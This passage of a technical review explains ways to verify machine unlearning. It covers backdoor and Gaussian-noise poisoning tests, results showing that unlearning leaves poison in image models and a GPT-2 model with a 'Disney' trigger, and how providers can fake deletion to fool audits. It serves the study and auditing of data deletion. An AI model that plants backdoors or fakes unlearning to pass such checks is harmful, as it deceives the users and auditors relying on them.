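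A user would not notice this difference. With 30 queries, q = 11.6% and a false accusation rate of at most 0.001, she reports that the provider kept her data only if the backdoor succeeds at least 11 times. A model with a success rate of 14.6% reaches that number in about two of every thousand tests. She would need about 2,300 queries to detect the difference nine times out of ten, which is realistic only for a provider testing itself.

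The unlearned model also differed from the retrained one on ordinary images. After 500 CIFAR-10 images were deleted, the two models agreed on about 92% of test images with the loose setting and 96.5% with the strict one. Two retrained models would also disagree on some images, so a tester should measure that disagreement before attributing the whole difference to the unlearning method.

### Eight methods and four kinds of poison

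*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2024) tested eight approximate unlearning methods proposed by other researchers. It gave each method the full set of poisoned examples as its forget set, which is the easiest case.

| Method | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Continues training on the retain set |
| Noisy gradient descent | Does the same, with random noise added to each step |
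| Gradient ascent | Trains the model to do worse on the forget set |
| NegGrad+ | Combines gradient descent on the retain set with gradient ascent on the forget set |
| EUk | Resets the last few layers and trains them again on the retain set |
| CFk | Continues training only the last few layers on the retain set |
| SCRUB | Trains a copy to imitate the old model on the retain set and differ from it on the forget set |
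| Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) | Shrinks parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to other data |

The image model was ResNet-18, a standard network, trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. The language model was the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, fine-tuned for 10 epochs to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each method could use up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training or fine-tuning. The researchers also tried smaller budgets, because a method that takes nearly as long as retraining has little use.

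They used four kinds of poison.

- **Backdoor poison**, in the language model only. The researchers changed the labels of all 355 training reviews that mentioned "Disney", so that the word became a trigger. They measured the response on 58 test reviews.
- **Targeted poison**, in the image model. Small changes to 750 training images made the model misclassify one particular test image.
- **Indiscriminate poison**, in the image model. Changes of unlimited size to between 750 and 1,250 images lowered accuracy on all test images.
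- **Gaussian poison**, in both models. The researchers added random noise to training examples and looked for traces of it afterwards.

No method removed all four poisons. The results for indiscriminate poison are the easiest to compare, because success means recovering the accuracy of a retrained model. These are the test accuracies after ten epochs of unlearning.

| Model | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
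|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Gradient descent | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| CFk | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
| EUk | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Retrained | 89.24% | 89.24% | 89.24% |

Gradient descent recovered 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy. According to the paper's text, SCRUB "completely fails" on this poison, but the table shows that it recovered between half and three quarters of the lost accuracy. CFk and EUk left the model less accurate than before. Both keep the earlier layers fixed, so the poison may have already damaged the features that the last layers rely on.

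The retrained model's accuracy also varies with the budget, from 87.04% at two epochs to 89.24% at ten, and it is higher than every unlearning method's at every budget. If retraining used the same number of epochs as unlearning, the provider would have done better to retrain.

Success against one kind of poison was a poor predictor of success against the others. Gradient descent repaired most of the damage to accuracy but typically left the targeted and Gaussian poison in place. EUk and noisy gradient descent reduced the traces of Gaussian noise in a GPT-2 model with a classification layer, but they did not remove the backdoor from a version that wrote its answer as text. Gradient ascent reduced the Gaussian and targeted poison in the image model but lowered its accuracy by well over ten percentage points, and it did not produce a similar improvement in GPT-2.

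SSD is the clearest example of a method that can pass a trigger test and still leave poison behind. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, earlier studies found that SSD at least partly removed simple image triggers, even when the provider knew only some of the poisoned examples. In their own tests, it failed even when the provider knew all of them. They attribute the difference to their more adversarial poisons. A provider that relied on the earlier trigger tests would have rated SSD more highly than these results justify.

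The study also has gaps. The targeted attack failed for about 71 of the researchers' 100 test images, so those images provided no evidence about unlearning. The backdoor test used only 58 reviews, so each one changes the success rate by 1.7 percentage points. The image experiments included no trigger like the user's four pixels, and both models are small by current standards.

*MUBox* (2025) partly fills the gap for image triggers. It tested unlearning on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 backdoored images, and in separate runs with 2,500 or 5,000 wrongly labelled ones. How well the methods removed the poison again depended on the type and setting of the attack. One method, PGU, no longer maintained accuracy when the number of wrongly labelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

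### Gaussian poisoning

Gaussian poisoning tests for traces of marked examples without giving the model a trigger to learn. The tester adds random noise ξ to a training image x, drawing the noise for each input value from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The label stays correct. The tester keeps the pair (x, ξ), and the provider trains on x + ξ.

Noise of this kind has no pattern that could help or mislead the classifier, so accuracy hardly changes. But each training step depends on the noisy image, and a little of the noise therefore ends up in the parameters. To find it, the tester calculates the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input values of the clean image. This gradient lists how much the loss would change if each input value changed slightly. The score for one image is

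I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (s‖g‖),

where ⟨g, ξ⟩ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.

Suppose an image has four pixels, with s = 0.5, ξ = (0.6, −0.2, 0.3, −0.5) and g = (3, 0, 4, 0). Then ⟨g, ξ⟩ = 1.8 + 1.2 = 3. The length of g is 5, so the score is 3/(0.5 × 5) = 1.2.

If the model has never seen the noise, g doesn't depend on ξ, and the score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. True deletion should restore this distribution. A single score of 1.2 is therefore only weak evidence that the noise still affects the model, since about one in nine unrelated noise vectors scores at least as high. The average over many images is much more informative. After true deletion, the average over 750 images has a standard deviation of 1/√750, or 0.037, so it would be further than about 0.12 from zero by chance only once in a thousand tests.

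Pawelczyk and colleagues found positive averages when the noise was in the training data, though negative ones might have been expected because training on the noisy image should lower the loss in the direction of the noise. A tester should therefore count either a clearly positive or a clearly negative average as a trace.

Their main measure is the share of the planted noise that an auditor could recognise while wrongly flagging 1% of fresh noise vectors. After true deletion, the auditor recognises 1%, no better than guessing. With an average score of 1, the auditor recognises about 9%, and with an average of 2, about 37%. No method reduced this share to the level of retraining in both the image model and the language model. Noisy gradient descent came closest on CIFAR-10 and kept accuracy high, but lowered accuracy by about ten points on the film reviews.

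Membership inference gave much more favourable results for the same models, and most of the methods appeared to work. However, the standard attack could hardly detect the forget set even before unlearning, so its failure afterwards was not evidence of deletion.

The published pseudocode for the test contains two errors that would distort its results. First, a comment lists the standard deviation of the average score after perfect unlearning as 1. That is right for a single score but about 27 times too large for an average of 750, and a tester who used it would miss almost any trace. Second, the pseudocode divides by s twice when calculating the scores after unlearning, but only once for the scores before it. With s² = 0.32, the variance used for CIFAR-10, the extra division makes the remaining trace look 77% larger than it is.

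Gaussian poison for the image model took about half a minute to prepare, compared with half an hour for targeted poison and a week for indiscriminate poison. Because text consists of words, not numbers, the researchers added the noise to the numerical vectors that represent the words inside the model.

Unlike a backdoor test, this test requires access to gradients, so it suits a provider or an auditor with a copy of the model. The paper calls the noise visually undetectable, but that depends on how the provider scales its pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, noise with a variance of 0.32 would be obvious.

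An average score clearly different from zero shows that some influence of the noisy examples remains, however the model responds to triggers. An average near zero is weaker evidence that their influence is gone, because the examples may have left traces that this score can't detect. The score also doesn't directly measure what the model learned from images without noise.

### Whether marked data is easier or harder to remove

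The 2025 paper *SMS* questions whether a missing backdoor shows anything about genuine images. It treats backdoored and genuine images as separate datasets and claims that, during approximate unlearning, accuracy falls much faster on the backdoored ones.

The difference in speed is weak evidence for the objection, because perfect deletion would produce it too. The digit classifier learned from thousands of people's 3s, so it should still recognize one user's genuine 3s after retraining without her data. But it should stop labeling 3s with her trigger as "7", since only her data taught it to do that. Accuracy on her genuine images would barely change, while the trigger's success rate would fall from about 96% to 11%.

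The objection doesn't depend on that evidence, however. The trigger and the handwriting affect the model in different ways, and an approximate update isn't guaranteed to remove both equally.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison may instead be harder to remove than ordinary data. They offer two explanations, which they tested on simple models. In one experiment, with a logistic regression classifier trained on ResNet-18 features, deleting up to 384 poisoned examples moved the weights much further than deleting the same number of ordinary ones, so an update with a limited budget would have to move them further.

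The other experiment concerned the direction of the change. The researchers trained a linear regression on 10,000 synthetic examples and compared deleting 1,000 poisoned examples with deleting 3,200 ordinary ones. They chose 3,200 so that both deletions required a change of the same size. For the poisoned examples, the steps that training on clean data would take were almost at right angles to the required change, so they would make little progress toward it. Continued training on the retain set might therefore leave the poison almost untouched.

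If this also holds for deep networks, a failed test overstates how much of the ordinary data remains, and a passed test is more reassuring than *SMS* suggests. Whether it holds probably depends on the unlearning method. Training only on the retain set never uses the marked images, so it may well miss the direction in which they moved the model. Gradient ascent works directly on the marked images and could break the link between trigger and label long before it removes anything else. But the simple models were trained on indiscriminate and targeted poison, not triggers, so neither experiment settles whether this holds for a four-pixel backdoor.

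A provider can test this on its own system by creating an account in which some images carry the trigger and the target label, and others carry Gaussian noise and the correct label. The provider then deletes the whole account and measures the backdoor success rate and the average noise score. If the success rate falls to q but the noise score stays well above zero, the method has removed the trigger response but left some influence of the correctly labelled images. This test comes closer to the user's concern, although the noisy images still differ from her unaltered ones.

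### Where the argument from exact deletion stops

Defenders of the backdoor test can answer the objection if the provider uses exact unlearning, because retraining without an account's data removes its marked and genuine images together. They can then base their conclusion about the genuine images on how the provider deletes data, without relying on any resemblance between the two kinds of image.

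A backdoor test also requires that the deletion request cover both the genuine and the marked samples. In the *SMS* experiments, a backdoor-based test still gave a positive result 100% of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after full retraining had removed genuine samples. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the rate fell from 93.3% to 93.1%. Presumably the marked images had stayed in the training data. A user who asks for the deletion of a few photographs but keeps her account open could see the same result, and it would be wrong to accuse the provider of not deleting them.

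The argument no longer applies when the provider adjusts the existing parameters, because no single step then removes both kinds of image. An outside user usually can't tell which method the provider used, since she sees only labels and a low success rate could come from either method. To draw a conclusion about her genuine images, she has to trust the provider's description of its method or have an auditor check it.

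### The retrained model as the standard

A provider that uses an approximate method should compare the unlearned model's backdoor success rate with that of a model retrained without the forget set, because unlearning is supposed to produce a model that such retraining could have produced. It isn't safe to assume that the retrained model's rate would be zero, or one divided by the number of classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the second assumption gives 0.1%, but He and colleagues measured about 11% in the retrained model. A tester who expected 0.1% would have concluded that even retraining had failed. Sommer and colleagues measured 0.08% in their experiments, and the difference is probably because He and colleagues restricted their backdoor test to ten randomly chosen classes.

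Poor performance on the forget set isn't a safe standard either. Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that a retrained model should fail on the forget set if that set contained a whole class, since the retrained model has never seen that class. If the forget set was a random sample, the retrained model should do about as well on it as the original model did. If it consisted of images that the original model misclassified, nobody can predict the result without retraining.

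A success rate below that of the retrained model is also a discrepancy. Suppose the retrained digit classifier answers "7" on 11% of triggered images, mostly because some of them really show a 7, and the unlearned model never answers "7" on these images. The unlearned model has learned to avoid "7" when the four trigger pixels are present, so it still reacts to the trigger. Someone who knew the trigger could use it to tell the unlearned model from the retrained one, since a model with a true rate of 11% would give no hits in 100 queries only about nine times in a million.

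Methods that push the model away from the forget set, such as gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB, are the most likely to overcorrect in this way. The user's decision rule can't detect overcorrection because it checks only for too many hits, which indicate retention. A provider should also check for too few. With q = 11%, 1,000 queries and a 0.1% risk of a false alarm, it should investigate if there are fewer than about 78 hits or more than about 142.

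Leaving out test images of 7s makes the ordinary test more sensitive, but it also hides overcorrection, because the retrained model's rate is then already close to zero and an overcorrected model's rate can't be much lower. The provider should test triggered 7s separately, because an overcorrected model misclassifies more of them than a retrained model, which classifies nearly all of them correctly.

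Even a badly damaged model can match the retrained model's backdoor success rate. In the tests with indiscriminate poison, gradient ascent left the image model with 10% accuracy on ten classes. If such a model's predictions were spread evenly across the classes, it would give the target label to about 10% of triggered images, close to the rate after retraining. The provider should therefore always report clean accuracy alongside the success rate.

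Training involves chance, so a provider needs several retrained models to tell whether a two-point gap comes from the unlearning method or from an unusual training run. Pawelczyk and colleagues averaged their results over eight runs for most image experiments and five for the language model.

Retraining is the right standard only if the provider knows the complete forget set. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) considers a provider that has found only some of an attacker's examples. If the provider retrains on everything else, the model learns the trigger again from the examples that were missed. For instance, if an attacker planted 500 images and the provider found 400, the other 100 might be enough to restore the backdoor. To repair its model, the provider needs a lower attack success rate than the retrained model has. This problem doesn't arise when a provider tests its own deletion, since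 it planted the data and has a full list.

### Whether the trigger can return

A model can stop responding to a trigger and still retain most of what it learned about the trigger. The unlearning update may have changed only the last step, in which the model turns its internal features into a label, and later training could reverse that change. Neither Pawelczyk and colleagues nor He and colleagues trained their models further after unlearning to see whether the trigger response returned, so their tests would have counted a dormant backdoor as removed.

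A provider also can't expect ordinary training to finish an incomplete deletion. In He and colleagues' original models, the marked images were all in one block, and the model then trained on all the later blocks without them. On SVHN, with 1,000 blocks, the success rate was 82.5% when the marked images were in the first block and 83.2% when they were in the hundredth. Nearly all of the training came after the first block, and it hardly weakened the trigger.

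A provider can look for a dormant backdoor by treating the unlearned model and a retrained one in exactly the same way.

1. Train copies of both on the same new, unmarked data, and measure the success rate after each pass. If it rises only in the unlearned model, ordinary updates can revive the trigger.
2. Train fresh copies of both on a few newly marked images, for example 5, then 10, then 20, and measure again each time.
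3. Repeat both steps with an unused trigger, to check whether the unlearned model simply learns any trigger faster.

Suppose that after further training on ten marked images, the backdoor's success rate is 60% in the unlearned model and 13% in the retrained one, while both models learn the unused trigger equally slowly. The unlearned model must then have kept something from the deleted images that made the backdoor easier to relearn. The provider's first measurement would not have shown this, because both models started at about 11%.

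The same procedure works for a language model, with the trigger phrase in place of the pixels. Both copies should start from the same pretrained model, since a phrase such as "Disney" already has associations unrelated to the deleted reviews. The new, unmarked text in the first step should also include the phrase in ordinary use. Otherwise the provider won't learn how the model reacts when real users write about Disney films.

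## Tests that use other planted signals

The plain backdoor test has weaknesses that more queries can't fix. Anyone who inspects the uploads can see the wrong labels, and a provider can remove the trigger response without deleting anything. After approximate unlearning, a missing response is also weak evidence about whether the genuine images were unlearned. Researchers have addressed these problems one at a time by changing what the user plants or what she measures. Each change adds a requirement that usually determines who can run the test.

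### Invisible triggers

*Verifying in the Dark* (2024) keeps the backdoor test but hides the trigger. The user still plants the trigger before training and measures the backdoor success rate after deletion. The design is also meant to stop providers from forging evidence that they deleted the data.

One way to hide a trigger is to blend it into the image. If x is the image, s the trigger and v the strength of the blend, each pixel the trigger covers becomes (1 − v)·x + v·s. Under a white trigger, a grey pixel with brightness 0.5 turns white at v = 1, but only brightens to 0.6 at v = 0.2.

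*SMS* measured the effect of fading the mark on CIFAR-10, using an existing backdoor test called MIB and a small digit 7 in the corner of each marked photograph. At v = 0.2 the digit was almost invisible, yet the test still detected the planted data in the trained model 97.67% of the time, compared with 100% at full strength. Accuracy on clean images fell from 89.24% with the full mark to 88.63% with the faint one, probably because the model had to learn different labels for nearly identical images. *SMS* also reports that the triggers in *Verifying in the Dark* somewhat weakened verification, and it classes that test as suitable only for exact unlearning.

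An invisible trigger doesn't hide a wrong label, so it helps most against providers who look for odd patterns in images but don't check whether the labels match.

### Backdoors that appear after deletion

In the plain test, a working trigger is evidence that the provider kept the data, but in DuplexGuard it is evidence that the provider deleted them. *Privacy Preservation through Practical Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes DuplexGuard as a pair of watermarks that lets a dataset's owner check whether a model is using the data or has deleted them. According to Xue and colleagues, the owner plants a forget subset and a matching "emergent" subset. The backdoor stays inactive while the model has both subsets and becomes active once the provider removes the forget subset.

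Removing data can create a response. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* describes an attack, UBA-Inf, that does this with camouflage, meaning planted samples that suppress a backdoor while they remain in the training data. The digit classifier can illustrate the idea, with invented numbers and without following DuplexGuard's exact construction.

1. The user uploads 100 images with her four pixels and the label "7", and another 300 with the same pixels and their correct labels.
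2. The classifier trains on all of them. Three quarters of the images with these pixels have correct labels, so it mostly learns to ignore the pixels. She measures a success rate of 15%.
3. She asks the company to delete the 300 correctly labelled images and leaves the other 100 in place.
4. If the company retrains without the 300, every remaining image with the pixels has the label "7". The new classifier learns the backdoor, and the success rate rises to 90%.
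5. If the company does nothing, the rate stays at 15%.

A high success rate is evidence of deletion because it is hard to produce by accident. Further training, backdoor defences and damage to the model all tend to lower the rate, so none of them could be mistaken for deletion. If the user accepts 20 or more hits in 30 queries as proof, a company that kept the 300 images would pass about twice in ten billion tests, and a company that deleted them would fail about once in 11,000.

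Those odds depend on the backdoor forming as planned. If a defence stops it from forming, an honest company fails the test. In the plain test, the same defence would help a dishonest company pass. A low rate after deletion should therefore count as inconclusive.

The test also requires some planted data to stay in the training set, so it doesn't suit a user who wants to close her account unless a second account holds the emergent subset. With approximate unlearning, the rate might rise only part of the way, and the provider would need a retrained model to tell how far it should have risen.

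The test creates a safety risk because a provider that honestly deletes the data ends up with a working backdoor in its live model. This may do little harm in a digit classifier, but if the model decides who may enter a building, anyone who knew the trigger might get in. Screening the model before the deletion would reveal little, since the backdoor isn't active yet, and a provider has no obvious way to tell an attacker's deletion request from an audit. The user can ask for the emergent subset to be deleted as soon as she has her result, but the model stays vulnerable until the provider has carried out that request too. A provider that tests itself this way should use a copy of the model.

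### Trigger samples and reaction samples

A provider that receives a deletion request for marked images can see the trigger in them. In *Really Unlearned?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed that briefly training the model on those images with their true labels stopped the backdoor test from detecting the data, although the provider had deleted nothing. Their alternative, IndirectVerify, has the user request deletion of one set of images and check the result on a different image.

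She checks an image called the reaction sample. Suppose it is a 3 that she has never uploaded and that the classifier classifies correctly. She slightly alters a set of training images, the trigger samples, without changing any labels, so that a model trained on them will classify this 3 as an 8. If the company deletes the trigger samples, the model should classify the 3 correctly again.

To craft the trigger samples, she calculates two gradients on a model of her own. Φ is the gradient of the loss on the reaction sample if its label were "8", and Ψ is the average gradient on the trigger samples with their real labels. She then alters the trigger samples to minimise

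1 − ⟨Φ, Ψ⟩ / (‖Φ‖‖Ψ‖).

Suppose a model has two parameters and Φ = (3, 4). If Ψ starts at (4, −3), the two gradients are at right angles and the formula gives 1. If altering the images changes Ψ to (4, 3), the formula gives 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. Each training step that fits the altered images then also moves the model towards reading the image of the 3 as an "8".

The influence function from certified removal can be used to predict the effect of deletion. If Δθ is the deletion step for the trigger samples, the loss on the reaction sample changes by approximately the product of that loss's gradient and Δθ, which should be strongly negative. The formula printed in *Really Unlearned?* has the wrong sign. Using it as printed would select training images that help the model classify the reaction sample correctly, but the test needs images that mislead the model. The experiments appear to use the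 correct order.

One of those experiments looked for suitable pairs in unaltered data. For each of five MNIST digits that a simple model misread, retraining the model without the single most harmful training image corrected the error. Removing a random image instead did not correct it. The same search failed with a larger network on CIFAR-10, so IndirectVerify creates its pairs.

The main tests used two types of network and five image datasets, with full retraining as the unlearning method. The models misclassified all the chosen reaction samples before deletion and classified all of them correctly afterwards. The two evasion methods the researchers had devised against older tests didn't change this result. Altering up to 4% of the training images changed accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than 0.01%.

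But the main tests altered 5% of the training data, which is 2,500 images on CIFAR-10, and few individual users supply that many. The user must also know the model's architecture, though not its training settings, and either have the computing power to craft the images or rely on a trusted third party.

One reaction sample gives only one yes-or-no result, and ordinary further training might correct that sample without any deletion. If this happened to one sample in five, five independent samples would all be corrected by chance about three times in 10,000. Xu and colleagues leave this kind of statistical testing to future work.

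Their argument that the provider can't identify the reaction sample is also weak. They say that each reaction sample leads to a different set of trigger samples, and that not every possible set comes from a reaction sample. Neither point would stop a provider from searching its query log for an image whose gradient matches that of the deleted set. The search might be difficult in practice, but the paper doesn't test it.

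### A planted feature

The feature injection test of Izzo and colleagues adds an artificial feature to a small part of the forget set. Xue and colleagues explain that the feature is highly predictive of the label, so the model comes to rely on it. Effective unlearning should greatly reduce that reliance.

The test is easiest to follow in a linear model. A provider that runs the digit classifier could add a 785th input to the 784 pixel values, set it to 1 for 100 planted images of 8s, and leave it at 0 for every other image. Training gives the new input a positive weight because it is 1 only for images of 8s. If the model is retrained without the planted images, the input is always 0 and can't improve any prediction, so regularisation pushes its weight to exactly zero. If the weight was 2.4 before an approximate update and is 0.6 afterwards, a quarter of the planted effect remains.

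The random term in certified removal makes the retrained weight vary around zero with a standard deviation of σ/(nλ), where n is the number of retained images. For the settings used earlier (σ = 10, λ = 0.001 and about 12,000 images), this is about 0.83, so a remaining weight of 0.6 in one model could come from the random term alone. The provider would have to average over many training runs.

A provider or an auditor with access to the parameters can read the planted feature's weight directly. In a deep network, no single weight represents the feature, so the tester compares predictions with the feature switched on and off. An outside user could plant the feature only if the data had an input that nobody else used, such as a corner pixel that is black in all other images. The test needs no wrong labels and gives a graded result, which makes it useful for approximate methods on simple models.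 However, the signal it measures is artificial, as it is with a trigger.

### Marking genuine images

*SMS*, short for self-supervised model seeding, is meant to tie the signal to the genuine images. The user blends a personal mark, the seed, into the images she wants to be able to delete, without changing their labels. The seed could encode a name or a secret key, but in the experiments it was a small picture of a digit with added noise.

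Since the seed is unrelated to the label, an ordinary classifier would be unlikely to learn it. The provider therefore has to train the model on a second task, reconstructing each input image. The two tasks share all but the last layers of the network. To check a deletion, the user sends one of her seeded images and examines the reconstruction with a small classifier she has trained on seeded and unseeded copies of her data. If the reconstruction no longer contains her seed, she concludes that the provider has deleted the image.

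When 0.6% of the training images contained seeds, the test gave these results for images the provider was asked to delete. Sharded retraining here means the SISA method with five shards.

| Dataset | Seed found before deletion | After full retraining | After sharded retraining | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.67% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| CelebA | 95.38% | 2.05% | 3.41% | 40% |

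The extra time is relative to training without any verification. The paper's figure of roughly 10–20% extra time is relative to a backdoor test, and its timings for that comparison give 11–24%. Clean accuracy was slightly higher than without the seeds, perhaps because reconstruction helped the network learn more about the images. The seed also disappeared after variational Bayesian unlearning, an approximate method.

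Hiding the seed by making it fainter makes the test less reliable. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate before deletion fell from 97.67% at full strength to 86.33% at v = 0.4 and 65.67% at v = 0.2. The backdoor test stayed almost as reliable at the same strengths, because changing the label teaches the model to recognize even a faint mark.

*SMS* argues that since reconstruction stores far more information than a label does, a missing seed proves that the model has forgotten the image. But the model could lose some of that information and keep the rest. The paper acknowledges work showing that a dishonest provider could erase the part of the model that represents the seed and leave the rest of the user's data. A network that is good at copying images might also reproduce a seed it has never seen, which would make an honest deletion look like a failure. That didn't happen often in these tests,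 but a user could check for it with an unused seed.

### Watermarked text

A language model has no fixed set of labels. Researchers often judge unlearning in such a model by whether it gets worse at questions about the deleted text. Lu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *WaterDrum* that such measures can fail when the forget set and the retain set are similar. Suppose two newspapers cover the same election and one asks for its articles to be deleted. Even after a perfect deletion, the model should still be able to answer questions about the election from the other paper's articles.

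With WaterDrum, each data owner uses a private key to watermark their text before anyone trains on it. A model trained on the text produces output with a trace of the watermark, which the owner can detect with the key. If the deletion works, the trace disappears.

In a simplified watermark, the key divides every pair of synonyms, such as "begin" and "start", into a preferred and an unpreferred word, and the owner edits the articles to use the preferred words more often. In 200 such choices, a model that wasn't trained on the articles should use about 100 preferred words, with a standard deviation of about 7. If it uses 130, that is more than four standard deviations above chance, which is strong evidence of the watermark. If it uses 104 after the deletion, the owner can no longer detect a trace. The second newspaper has a different key, so its articles don't produce the same pattern.

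The owner needs only the model's output and the key, which is useful because retraining a large language model for comparison is rarely practical for one deletion request. Lu and colleagues also released benchmark datasets for comparing unlearning algorithms at different degrees of similarity between the forget set and the retain set.

A missing watermark is still only limited evidence of unlearning, because a model might lose the owner's characteristic word choices but keep the facts in the articles. The method also can't help owners who published their text before adding a watermark, which includes almost everyone whose writing was used to train existing models.

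### Inspecting internal representations

Every test described so far needs someone to prepare the data before training. In *EVE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this inefficient and propose customised perturbations as an alternative for approximate unlearning. Other methods plant no signals and give the tester more access to the model.

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, start from the problem that a provider controls its model's answers. They built two kinds of fake deletion. One changed only the model's final layer, and the other intercepted queries about the deleted images and returned answers borrowed from other images. Three tests based on outputs, none of them a backdoor test, accepted about 97% of these fakes. The interception works only on exact copies of the deleted images, so it wouldn't catch the new images containing the trigger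 that a backdoor tester sends.

Their own test is called representation unlearning verification (RUV). An auditor runs the original model and the supposedly unlearned one in a system that reveals how each model represents an image internally, but not its parameters. For each image in the forget set, RUV compares the two models in four ways:

- whether different units in the network respond to the image
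- how far the direction of its internal vector has moved
- whether its nearest neighbours among a set of reference images have changed
- whether it has become less close to other images of its class, relative to what is normal for that model.

RUV measures the change in neighbours by dividing the number of images the two lists share by the number of different images across both lists, then subtracting the result from 1. If each list has ten images and they share four, the lists contain 16 different images, and the change is 1 − 4/16, or 0.75.

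Any update moves representations somewhat, so RUV makes the same measurements on an equal number of retained images and subtracts the average. It then shuffles the images between the two groups many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. To pass, the model's second-largest of four standardised differences must exceed the limit set by the shuffled results, so one unusual measurement isn't enough. For example, if the four differences are 5.1, 3.8, 1.2 and 0.4 and the limit is 2.1, the model passes because 3.8 exceeds 2.1.

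The researchers tested RUV on three image datasets with retraining, sharded retraining and four approximate unlearning methods. It correctly identified 98.9% of genuine whole-class deletions and 94.9% of genuine deletions of individual samples, and it rejected more than 99% of the fakes. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, one check took 4.37 seconds and used 1,684 MB of memory. TruVRF, an earlier test by Zhou and colleagues that also plants nothing, took 91.2 seconds and used 2,528 MB. TruVRF also needs access to the parameters because it measures gradients.

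These figures make RUV look stricter than it is, because they count every approximate deletion that RUV accepts as a correct judgment. RUV accepted SCRUB and selective synaptic dampening, although Pawelczyk and colleagues found that both could leave poison behind. Acceptance therefore shows that the provider changed how the model represents the data it was asked to delete, but not that the provider removed all of that data's influence.

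RUV has particular trouble detecting partial deletions. When the provider removed only three quarters of the requested data before retraining, RUV still accepted the result 84% of the time for class requests and 65% for sample requests. TruVRF can help because it also estimates how much data the provider removed, with an error of 4.8% to 8.2%. RUV also wrongly rejected about 4% of full retrainings after sample requests, while a backdoor tester can choose a false accusation rate of 0.1%. The auditor also has to trust that the inspected model is the one customers use.

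### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof checks what the provider did without looking for traces in the model. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The method works only for exact unlearning by retraining.

1. Before any deletion, the provider publishes commitments to the training data and the model. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, since it hides the contents but prevents the provider from changing them later.
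2. A user privately tells the provider which of her records to delete.
3. The provider retrains without those records and publishes a commitment to the new model.
4. It also publishes a proof that it trained the new model correctly on the committed data minus the deleted records.

To remove a record, the provider sets bits that mask it in every gradient calculation. The committed dataset and the structure of the proof stay the same, and outsiders can't tell which records the provider deleted or how many. The bits can also mask a whole class or part of a record, such as the pixels that show a face.

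A correct proof of training isn't enough, because a provider that chose the small batches of examples used in training could pick ones without the user's image that push the model in almost the same direction as batches with it. zkUnlearner prevents this by selecting the batches with a random function whose output anyone can check. Random selection doesn't help if another record is nearly identical to the deleted one, so the provider must also prove how similar the updates from the remaining records are. Suspicious matches then need a separate decision, since another user may legitimately have contributed the same picture.

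The user needs no access to the model and doesn't have to plant anything. The provider does nearly all the work, since it has to retrain in full and compute a proof that covers every training step. It can spread this work over several users by handling their requests together. The proof covers the committed model, so the user would need further evidence that the live service runs that model.

### Choosing a test

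The plain backdoor test is still the easiest for an outside user whose provider retrains, because it needs no help from the provider. The other tests are worth their extra requirements when the user needs to check a different claim or the provider uses a method other than retraining.

| Claim to check | Test | Access needed | Unlearning method | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider retrained without my account | Plain backdoor test | Control of own data and labels; predicted labels | Exact | Visible wrong labels |
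| The same, where the provider screens images | Invisible trigger | As above | Exact | Somewhat weaker signal; labels still wrong |
| The provider removed one subset of my data | DuplexGuard | Control of two subsets, one of which stays in training | Clearest with retraining | Leaves an active backdoor |
| The provider removed my altered images and didn't just correct its answers about them | IndirectVerify | Model architecture; about 5% of the training data; predicted labels | Tested with full retraining | Too much data for most single users |
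| An update removed a known artificial effect | Feature injection | Control of an unused input; preferably the parameters | Exact or approximate, especially for linear models | Says little about ordinary features |
| The model no longer reproduces the mark in my genuine images | SMS | Provider must add a reconstruction task | Exact or approximate | About 40% more training time |
| A language model no longer shows traces of my text | WaterDrum | Watermark added before training; private key; model output | Any method for language models | Can't check text published without a watermark |
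| The provider changed how the model represents the requested data | RUV | Both models' internal representations; forget set and retained examples | Exact or approximate | Often accepts partial deletion |
| The provider retrained correctly without the requested records | zkUnlearner | Published commitments and proof | Exact only | Full retraining plus a proof of every step |
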